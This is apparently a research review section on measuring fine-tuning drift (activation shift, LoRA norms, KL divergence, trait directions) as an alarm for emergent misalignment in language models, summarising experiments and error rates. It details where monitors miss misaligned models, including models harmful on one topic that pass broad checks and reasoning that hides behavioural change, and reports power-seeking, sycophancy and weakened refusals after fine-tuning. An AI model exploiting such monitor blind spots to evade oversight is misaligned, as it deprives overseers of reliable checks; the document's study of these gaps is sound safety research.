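Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on very small models, including one with a single attention layer. They pretrained each model on two groups of artificial inputs, changed the answers for a few examples from the first group, fine-tuned on those, and measured the spillover to the second group. With 32 examples, spillover in the attention model rose from 0.006 when the groups had no directions in common to 0.149 when they shared all of them. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights greatly reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when the groups had a large overlap.

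They also found that the spillover grew when they moved the second group further from the first, and they take this as evidence against the idea that only similar inputs are at risk. But they increased the distance by making the inputs larger, and in the simplest of their models larger inputs automatically produce larger output changes.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could explain emergent misalignment, but they tested no language models and say the explanation still needs to be checked in them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks, far more than the theorem's few examples. Since γ is the smallest effect of any direction in the tangent space, it tends to fall as more examples add more directions, which weakens the guarantee. A low γ doesn't rule out a large effect, because the update may follow a direction with a larger effect than γ.

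Tangent-space overlap is also much less convenient than weight distance. Computing it for a language model would require a gradient as large as the model for every training example, and a set of prompts to represent the behaviour that should stay the same.

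## Tests of drift size against changes in character

To test whether drift size tracks character, researchers fine-tune models on harmful and harmless data, measure how far each model moves, and check whether those that moved furthest are the ones that began to misbehave. Nghiem and colleagues tested several drift measures this way in one experiment, which gives the miss rates and false-alarm rates a developer would want to know before relying on any of them.

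### The main experiment

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four small open chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on seven datasets. Each run used rank-16 LoRA and made two passes through 1,000 examples. They ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds and took 13 checkpoints per run, ten training steps apart.

Four of the seven datasets were used for calibration, to learn how drift relates to misbehaviour in each model: insecure code, harmful medical advice, school maths problems, and a mostly ordinary set in which a few answers comply with harmful requests. The other three were kept for the test: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. The test set contained 36 runs and 468 checkpoints.

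The researchers labeled each checkpoint by asking it 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade one answer to each. They discarded refusals, computer code and incoherent text, and counted the checkpoint as misaligned if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned. By this rule, 217 checkpoints were misaligned and 251 were safe. If all 72 answers are usable, five misaligned answers are enough to exceed 6%, so the label of a checkpoint near the threshold can depend on a single answer. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since all 36 labels stayed the same when Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers from the last checkpoint of each run.

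The researchers compared simple drift measures with their own monitor, which tracks how far the average activation moves along seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found each direction by comparing the starting model's activations under system prompts that called for the trait with its activations under prompts that called for the opposite. The monitor and the mean activation shift use the same 115 neutral prompts and a single layer.

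### How the measures scored

To estimate the share of misaligned answers from drift, the researchers fitted a separate regressor, or prediction formula, for each combination of drift measure and model, with four models in all. They fitted the regressors on the calibration runs, whose misaligned shares they had already measured. The alarm went off when the predicted share exceeded 6%.

| Measure | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
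|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| LoRA norm, whole model | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| LoRA norm, one value per layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

Mean activation shift was the best single-number measure of drift. It missed 52 of the 217 misaligned checkpoints, 27 of which were Llama checkpoints fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice.

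The LoRA norm for the whole model did no better than the training loss, which developers record anyway. This is a poor result because nearly all the runs shared the same training settings, which should make weight distances easiest to compare. Giving the regressor one norm per layer helped a great deal, so the location of the weight changes provides information that the total norm leaves out. But a list of norms is not a single overall measure, and someone has to fit a formula to combine them.

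The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 468 independent checkpoints. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 12% to 39% for mean activation shift and 7% to 31% for the per-layer norms. These intervals overlap too much to show which of the two misses less. The interval for the seven-trait monitor, 0.4% to 3.6%, is well below both. The LoRA miss rates are also slightly too low, because Nghiem and colleagues tried three kinds of regressor and used the one with the fewest misses on the test data for their main comparison. With another kind, the per-layer norms missed 33%.

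KL divergence and linear CKA were not among the measures, so the experiment gives no error rates for either.

The 2.0% false-alarm rate for mean activation shift is also partly due to the test data. Of the 36 runs, only the 12 on number sequences stayed safe throughout, and they moved the models only a little. They account for 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 come from runs on harmful advice, at points where the misaligned share was 6% or less. The test set therefore had no harmless run with a large drift, which is the case most likely to trigger a false alarm.

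### What the labelled runs contributed

A developer who only computes a mean activation shift won't get the results in the table, because the regressors were trained on labelled harmful and harmless runs of the same model. Pooling the four models also depends on the regression, which converts each model's drift into a predicted share of misaligned answers. These shares are comparable between models, though the raw drift values may not be.

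Nghiem and colleagues measured how much their own monitor depends on such runs. When they left harmful medical advice out of the calibration and then tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the misaligned checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In a second test, they left out every dataset of harmful advice and tested on those. The monitor missed only 7.6% of the misaligned checkpoints when the calibration included a dataset of reckless sports stories, which made all four models misaligned, but 68% without that dataset.

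The monitor therefore needs examples of misaligned models, though not necessarily ones trained on the same topic. This is a problem for a backstop, because a developer can produce labelled runs for kinds of harm researchers already know how to induce, but not for a change nobody has thought of.

The choice of directions also mattered. The researchers kept the same kind of regressor, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), but replaced the seven traits with seven features of style, such as humour and formality. The miss rate rose to 36.9%. With seven random directions it was 43.9%, worse than the 24.0% for the length of the whole shift. But the honesty direction was nearly enough on its own, with a miss rate of 2.8%. Since the labels cover many kinds of misaligned answers, a reading named after one trait evidently picks up changes in others.

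The advantage of the trait directions also depended on the type of regressor. When a linear formula replaced the random forest, the seven-trait monitor missed 16.6% of misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

### Harmless training that produces large drift

Nghiem and colleagues added a matched control to fill the gap in their test set. They took prompts from the dataset of reckless sports stories and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each. They then fine-tuned every model separately on the dangerous stories and on the safe ones, using three seeds for each set. The prompts and settings were identical, so only the content of the answers differed.

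In the table, drift is the length of the movement in the seven-trait space, divided by the length of the starting model's average activation. The drift values are the approximate midpoints of the intervals that Nghiem and colleagues report.

| Model | Drift, safe stories | Drift, dangerous stories | Misaligned answers, safe | Misaligned answers, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0% | 22.2% |
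| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.46% | 7.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0% | 21.7% |

In Llama and Qwen, the runs trained on safe stories gave almost no misaligned answers but still drifted 72% and 65% as far, respectively, as the runs trained on dangerous stories. The gap in drift was much wider in Mistral and Gemma. The dangerous stories produced more drift in all four models, so drift size ranked the two conditions correctly.

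This order does not always hold across models, because Llama drifted further on safe stories than any of the other three did on dangerous ones. If each of the four dangerous averages is paired with each of the four safe ones, the dangerous average is larger in 13 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.81. A single threshold for all four models would therefore produce either a false alarm on Llama or misses on the others.

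This drift was measured only along the seven trait directions, which had to be named first. The paper doesn't give the mean activation shift for these runs. Learning to write sports stories probably also moves the activations in directions unrelated to the seven traits, so the two conditions might be even harder to tell apart with a measure that includes those directions.

Longer training produces more false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned all four models for 626 steps, about five times as long as before, on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on drift size, measured along the main axis of movement in the seven-trait space, flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. On the shorter test runs, a similar alarm had falsely flagged 4.8%.

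The researchers then built an alarm that also used the number of training steps and the drift per step, and added a long harmless run to its calibration data. The new alarm flagged no Alpaca checkpoints in three of the models and 2.8% in Gemma. It also caught every misaligned checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. These results were sensitive to the alarm's threshold, which was a predicted probability of 50%. At 40% it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed a quarter of Llama's misaligned ones.

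Kaplan found the same kind of harmless movement in Qwen3.5-9B. He used Nghiem and colleagues' published code to measure how far his medical fine-tunes had moved along the trait directions. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading, and replacing all of that advice with harmful answers added a further shift about half as large.

Suppose the harmful answers add 100 units and both movements are in the same direction. Measured from the starting model, the reading is about 200 after training on correct advice, 220 when a quarter of the advice is harmful, and 300 when all of it is. Two runs on the same data with different seeds can differ by 16 units, so the 20-unit increase from one-quarter harmful advice is barely larger than the variation between seeds. Kaplan therefore compares every model with the one trained on correct advice, which removes the 200 units the runs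 share and makes the difference between harmful and harmless runs much easier to read.

Harmless data can also change a model's character. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on correct advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the starting model's. The test had only 35 questions, and Kaplan treats the result as exploratory because he hadn't planned the comparison. But some of the 200 units may reflect this loss of refusals, and using the harmless run as the reference would subtract it.

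Similarly, an alarm may be labeled false only because the test used for labeling missed a real change. Kaplan reports that Nghiem and colleagues also found that long fine-tuning on benign instruction data weakened resistance to sycophancy. If that happened in the Alpaca runs, some of those alarms detected a real change that the misalignment questions didn't measure.

### Drift that answers can hide

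Kaplan mainly wanted to build a more precise behavioural test, and his results show how easily such tests can mislabel a model. His self-interest test has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. It can detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, but the change must be about 6 to 8 points with reasoning off because the answers vary more.

He fine-tuned the model on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was harmful, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The table's second column gives the power-seeking reading as a percentage of its value when all the advice was harmful. The last two columns give the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest. All figures are relative to the model trained on correct advice.

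| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading | Change in answers, reasoning on | Change in answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | 49% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | 71% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | 94% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The internal reading rose steadily with the share of harmful data. With reasoning off, the change in the answers also grew steadily, but with reasoning on, the answers showed no detectable change until the share reached 90%. In a separate run with the 75% model, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop in aligned answers from 21 points to 5.

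A measured false-alarm rate may therefore include correct alarms. If a team had labelled Kaplan's models using only their default setting, it would have wrongly called the 75% model unchanged and counted a correct alarm from the internal reading as false.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, the internal reading and the answers moved in the same direction at different rates. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full value, while Kaplan's figures show that aligned answers about self-interest had fallen by 19 of an eventual 31 points, or about 61%. Kaplan nevertheless describes the behaviour as close to its full shift. The internal reading showed that the model had changed but overstated how much of the behavioural change had happened.

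Kaplan measured named traits and did not compute the total activation shift, KL or weight distance, so his results don't show that a trait-agnostic measure would have risen in the same way. It is encouraging that the effect of the harmful data was visible in the activations before it appeared in the answers, but a measure without trait directions would have had to detect that effect among everything else the training changed.

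Averaging can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven behavioural dimensions and averaged them into one score. The score didn't move, even though self-interest had fallen by about 18 points in a small sample. In an equally weighted average of seven dimensions, that fall would lower the score by only 2.6 points, which is within the noise of a test like his. Kaplan's score was based on the model's answers, not on internal drift, but any single number that averages over many behaviours has the same weakness.

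### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The experiments so far all used deliberately harmful training data. Most developers fine-tune for ordinary tasks, where the training method makes a large difference. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and on programming. They used supervised fine-tuning on example answers and, separately, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. They then ran a panel of 15 tests, including tests of refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and power-seeking.

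Across the 60 combinations of model and test, supervised fine-tuning changed the score by an average of 4.96 percentage points, ignoring the sign, and reinforcement learning changed it by 1.53. The researchers took 5 points as the smallest change that matters and found clear shifts in 18 of the 60 scores after supervised fine-tuning and in 3 after reinforcement learning, all in Llama 3.1 8B.

Supervised fine-tuning improved 28 of the scores, worsened 30 and left 2 unchanged, with individual changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. The gains and losses would largely cancel in a signed average of the panel.

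Elcock and colleagues then looked for matching changes inside the models. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal or power-seeking, they collected pairs of texts in which one showed the behaviour and the other didn't. They measured the distance between the two groups' average activations before and after training, then divided the second distance by the first. A ratio below 1 means the trained model separates the two groups less clearly than the starting model did.

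These ratios correlated with changes in the corresponding behaviour in all seven cases:

| Concept | Correlation with behavioural change |
|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 |
| Refusal | +0.81 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | +0.57 |

A correlation of 0.95 means that one quantity accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.57 means about a third. The weaker correlations are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.82 for coordination. Some of the relationship may come from mixing training methods, because supervised runs tend to have large changes both internally and in behavior, while reinforcement learning runs tend to have small ones. If so, the correlation would be weaker among runs that use the same method.

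Like Kaplan's readings, these ratios need a named concept and examples of it, so they belong with the trait panel rather than the backstop. The signs also differ between concepts. Elcock and colleagues suggest that some directions may represent the absence of a behaviour, or that a test may score the behaviour in reverse. Either is easy to resolve with a behavioural test for the concept, but without one a developer couldn't tell from the ratio whether the behaviour had increased or decreased.

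They also observed that the overall distance between the models' representations and those of the starting model grew steadily during supervised fine-tuning, even after a behaviour had begun to recover. In one run, for example, sycophancy got worse early and later partly recovered. A developer watching only the distance would have seen the model move further away while this trait was returning towards normal.

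### Equal training loss, unequal vulnerability

Training loss was a poor alarm in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, and an earlier study suggests why. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, stopping each run when the training loss reached 1.3 so that the amount of learning would be comparable. They then attacked the models with three automated methods that search for prompts to overcome refusals. The table gives the average attack success rate across the methods and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

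| Fine-tuning data | Successful attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.8% | 68.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 67.9 |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | 68.1 |
| Law | 21.7% | 68.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 68.0 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 42.5% | 67.1 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 61.7% | 66.5 |

At the same training loss, attacks succeeded three times as often on the most vulnerable fine-tuned model as on the least vulnerable one. The knowledge scores differ by less than two points, so they would have given little reason for suspicion either.

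Pandey and colleagues emphasise, on thin evidence, that ordinary specialist data, such as law and cybersecurity, also weakened the model. The success rates for single attack methods are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 test prompts. If there were 80, the largest rise for a specialist model, 5 points, would be only four prompts. The effect of the harmful datasets is far too large to be due to chance.

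They also tracked the models' activations and weights during training, but not in ways that show overall drift. Their activation measure compares each checkpoint with the one 50 steps earlier. It fell as training went on, so the models were changing more slowly, but a model that has almost stopped changing can still be far from where it started. Vulnerability, meanwhile, rose and fell between checkpoints with no consistent trend.

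The weight measure was the average of the norms of the two LoRA matrices, A and B, in each layer. Harmful data produced larger values in a few layers, particularly 17, 24 and 31. This fits Nghiem and colleagues' finding that norms are more informative layer by layer than in total. But the separate norms of A and B are a poor guide to the size of the update. The datasets also ranged from 476 to 52,002 examples, so the runs may have differed in length.

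### Rankings and thresholds

In these results, drift measures did much better at ranking models than at classifying them by a fixed threshold. Mean activation shift had an AUROC of 0.959 but missed a quarter of the misaligned checkpoints, because its calibrated threshold was too high for some test runs.

The matched control, in which Nghiem and colleagues used the linear regressor with their seven traits, gave a more extreme result. The regressor ranked Mistral's checkpoints perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but predicted more than 6% misaligned answers for every one, so all 45 safe checkpoints triggered the alarm. It ranked Qwen's checkpoints almost perfectly (0.993), but its predictions were too low, and the alarm missed all eight misaligned checkpoints. A different threshold for each model would have corrected almost all of these errors, but finding it would have required the labels.

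Changing the training method has a similar effect. Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, drift along the main axis of the seven-trait space reached its plateau within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. After that, drift size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. Nghiem and colleagues applied alarms calibrated on LoRA to 36 fully fine-tuned runs of the same models. With a linear regressor, drift size along that axis still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.916, but the alarm missed 48.4% of the misaligned ones. Lowering the threshold after the results were known reduced the misses to 9.7% and left the false-alarm rate at 2.6%.

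Moving to a new model can also worsen the ranking. The researchers calibrated the seven-trait monitor on the four smaller models and applied it to two with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4 it missed no misaligned checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. On Qwen 2.5 14B it missed all 55 misaligned checkpoints, and its AUROC fell to 0.832. Calibrating on that model's own runs lowered the miss rate to 16.4%. A developer would have had no reason to expect the failure on Qwen 2.5 14B, since the original calibration included a smaller model from the same family.

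The last experiment started with models that were already misaligned. The monitor, calibrated on runs from aligned starting models, raised no alarms in the nine test runs, so it missed every misaligned checkpoint. A measure of drift from the starting model can detect only what the latest fine-tuning changed, and these models were misaligned before it began.

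## KL as a predictor of forgetting and as a training penalty

Nghiem and colleagues did not test KL divergence, but two related lines of research offer some evidence on it. Some researchers check whether models that move further in KL lose more of their old skills. Others penalise KL during training and check whether the model still becomes misaligned.

### Forgetting and KL on the new task

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict the amount of forgetting regardless of training method. They fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, with different settings. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They measured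 forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. It also produced a smaller KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) on prompts from the new task. The researchers fitted a curve to forgetting against KL, with an R² of 0.71, and attributed the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

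Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version with a small image classifier. They first trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone to tell even from odd, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They measured forgetting by how much worse the classifier became at recognising clothing. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, the fit of forgetting against KL reached an R² of 0.96, and all the training methods followed the same curve.

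When a task has several correct answers, equally accurate models can drift by different amounts. For example, suppose that any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and that the starting model gives each even digit a probability of 12% and each odd digit 8%. A fine-tuned model that gives each even digit 20% is always right, and KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) is 0.51 nats. A model that answers 0 every time is also always right, but its KL is 2.12 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever answers the training data contains.

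Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task to test whether KL itself affects forgetting or just happens to differ between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They calculated which correct labels would require the least KL and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it comes only from the toy task, and the researchers say they still can't explain how a larger KL on a new task disrupts old skills.

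### Rival predictors

The toy task also allows a direct comparison of KL with other drift measures. Each R² in the table comes from fitting the same kind of curve to forgetting.

| Measure of drift | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
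| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activation change, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

Weight distance predicted forgetting poorly, even with Fisher weighting. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher weighting on images from the old task, so it had information that the KL measures lacked. Some models changed their weights a lot without forgetting, and others forgot a lot after a small change. For activation distance, different training methods followed separate curves, so the same distance could correspond to different amounts of forgetting.

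These results don't rule out all representation measures, because the comparison used plain distances between activations, not CKA. In a separate test, the researchers compared the language models on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training, using a version of CKA restricted to close neighbours. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both kinds of model did about equally well on the new task. The measure separated the method that caused little forgetting from the one that caused a lot, but two conditions are too few to show how well it would rank individual models.

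### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but KL was a much weaker predictor of how much a model forgot. They trained models on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 1B, including the average drop in score on other tests, in percentage points. KL is KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned), estimated from 100 examples.

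| Training | Instruction-following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | KL 2.6, loss 1.6 | KL 4.1, loss 0.3 | KL 70.6, loss −0.6 |
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | KL 52.4, loss 6.9 | KL 39.3, loss 34.6 | KL 796.7, loss 25.3 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | KL 61.1, loss 26.2 | KL 48.4, loss 28.9 | KL 1254.7, loss 24.2 |

Within each column, reinforcement learning has both the smallest KL and the smallest loss. Between columns, a higher KL does not always mean a larger loss. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a KL of 71 and no loss, while one of the general-knowledge runs had a KL of 39 and lost 35 points. Any KL threshold low enough to flag the damaged model would also have flagged the undamaged one.

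Across these nine runs and nine more with a small Qwen model, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). Much of this correlation comes from the difference between training methods. Among the twelve supervised runs alone, the correlation calculated from the published values is about 0.37, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few runs.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found even less consistent results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught chat models new facts from documents using ordinary fine-tuning, several variants of it, and context distillation, which trains a model to predict part of a document as if it had just read the preceding part. They correlated per-token KL on the training documents with the decline in two skills.

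| Model | Training documents | Instruction-following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical (BioASQ) | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical (BioASQ) | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, so in those three the models that drifted further tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six models, and with so few, it has to be above about 0.8 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of these comes close. The results don't support the idea that the near-perfect relationship in the toy task holds for language models in general, though they don't show that KL is useless either.

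The three studies are consistent if KL predicts forgetting fairly well when the task stays the same and the training methods differ widely, but poorly when the tasks differ or the methods are similar. A developer choosing a reference run for a KL measurement should therefore match the task as well as the training settings.

### From lost skills to character

A measure that predicts forgetting perfectly might still predict changes in character poorly. Forgetting means giving fewer correct answers on a skills benchmark, but a model's character can change while its skills stay intact, as Pandey and colleagues found with resistance to attacks.

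Forgetting is a loss of old behaviour, whereas a change of character may add behaviour that the starting model hardly ever showed. The success of KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) in the toy task is therefore no reason to drop KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting), which is better at detecting new behaviour.

Some of the forgetting scores include tests related to character. One of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Chen and colleagues included two sets of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts because fine-tuning often weakens safety training. But both groups averaged these results with scores for ordinary skills before comparing them with KL, so the correlations don't show whether KL tracks truthfulness or safety in particular.

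Another finding by Padmanabhan and colleagues gives some reason to expect a connection. Fine-tuning did the most damage to skills, such as instruction-following, that the model had gained when its developer turned it from a pretrained model into a chat assistant. In four models, the correlation between how much a skill had improved at that stage and how much fine-tuning later damaged it ranged from 0.56 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pulls a chat model back towards its pretrained state. Developers train refusals and an assistant's manner at the same stage, so the same process could erode those too, but it wouldn't explain a new trait that the fine-tuning data introduced.

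The choice of prompts is another difficulty. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a model could do before training. This makes the measurement practical, but most of the KL on those prompts may come from the change the developer wanted. A model trained on harmful medical advice could show a similar KL on medical questions to one trained on harmless advice, and only broader prompts would reveal that the first model also gives misaligned answers about marriage or money.

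### Penalising drift during training

Penalty experiments come closer to character because the researchers test for misalignment directly. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a KL term to the usual training loss:

total loss = training loss + λ × KL

The KL term compares the model in training with the starting model on the training examples. Each training step therefore balances fitting the data against staying close to the starting model. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used λ = 0.1. They also tested a feature penalty, which replaces KL with the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

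The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. GPT-4o-mini also graded answers to questions on the training topic that were held out from training. The figures in the table are percentages of misaligned answers.

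| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | General, feature penalty | On topic, no penalty | On topic, KL penalty | On topic, feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

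The KL penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misaligned answers to general questions. It also reduced the share of incoherent general answers from between 11% and 23% to between 0.5% and 2.3%. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. When that version was trained on legal advice, for example, the penalty reduced its misaligned general answers from 41% to 6%.

The penalty also weakened the harmful behaviour on the training topic, but by less, leaving 38% to 69% of it. Part of the reduction in general misalignment may therefore have come from the model learning less of the harmful data, as it would if training had stopped early. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the datasets mean little, but the reduction in general misalignment is large and appears in all four.

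The earlier bound on traits helps to explain why restraining KL can work. After unpenalised training on legal advice, misaligned answers to the general questions rose from 0.08% to 25%. If those rates are accurate, that rise requires a KL of at least 1.2 nats per answer on those questions. With the penalty, the rate rose to 2.2%, which requires at least 0.05 nats. The actual KL on the general questions could have been much higher, because these figures are minimums and the penalty was applied to the training examples instead.

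Kaczér and colleagues found that the feature penalty had almost no effect on misalignment, and that results hardly differed for values of λ from 0.01 to 1. The penalised models also learned the harmful topic as thoroughly as the unpenalised ones. Most likely, even the strongest penalty was too weak to hold the activations in place, so the result doesn't show that activation distance is unrelated to misalignment.

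### What the penalty does to wanted changes

A KL penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra exercises in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers on three sets of these exercises from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, the share stayed at 0% or 1%. On exercises with the normal meanings, the penalised model got 48% correct and the unpenalised model got 37%.

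The result was different for questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that is rare in chat models' training data. The starting model answered none of them correctly, ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 42%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 45%. The answers were copied from a given text, so perhaps the model could learn the task without choosing many words that it initially gave low probability. The algebra exercises, by contrast, required answers that contradicted what it had already learned.

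In reinforcement learning, stronger penalties led to lower final accuracy. Without a penalty, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems from 66% to 91%. Accuracy rose to 88% with a coefficient of 0.1 and 78% with 0.3, but fell to 61% with 1.0.

A KL penalty does not reliably protect old skills either. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on invented news, adding the penalty reduced the drop in its maths score from 13 points to 1, but the model also learned fewer of the new facts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the penalty reduced the drop only from 25 points to 22. For Llama 3.1 8B, it increased the drop in instruction-following from 17 points to 20. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting without a KL penalty as with one, except when they trained Llama models on instruction-following. They attribute reinforcement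 learning's advantage to training on the model's own current answers.

The algebra result is probably the most useful of these for designing an alarm. The training was meant to teach the model new meanings for the symbols, and this required a large KL on the algebra exercises. A developer who raised an alarm over that KL would be flagging the intended result of the training.

### Misalignment confined to one topic

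Kaczér and colleagues penalised KL on the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) instead penalised it on prompts outside the harmful training topic, leaving the model free to change within that topic. The model became misaligned within the topic and stayed largely normal outside it. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the misalignment became general again. Kaczér and colleagues, who discuss this work, say that very little unpenalised training was enough to cause this.

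Soligo, Turner and colleagues explain the reversion by arguing that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one topic. It needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Intuitively, a model that gives harmful advice about everything doesn't also have to learn when not to give it.

If that explanation is right, weight distance could rank such models in the wrong order. The model that is harmful on only one topic would have moved further from the starting weights than the model that is harmful everywhere. KL on broad prompts would rank them correctly, because the penalty keeps it low only in the narrow model. This is good evidence that KL on broad prompts tracks broad changes in behaviour, and it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation.

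The same experiment shows how a harmful model can pass the test. A developer who measured KL only on prompts outside the topic would find little drift, and would find little wrong using a trait panel of general questions. The model would still give harmful answers to users who asked about that topic.

Such a model can also arise without a KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues enlarged the insecure-code data by 5% with harmless examples. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the general questions but to 53% of the coding ones, about as many as with no defence. The researchers consider this a strength, because they wanted to prevent general misalignment without stopping customers from training unusual behaviour on a single task. The result is another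 reason to report KL separately for each topic when the person checking a model hasn't seen its training data.

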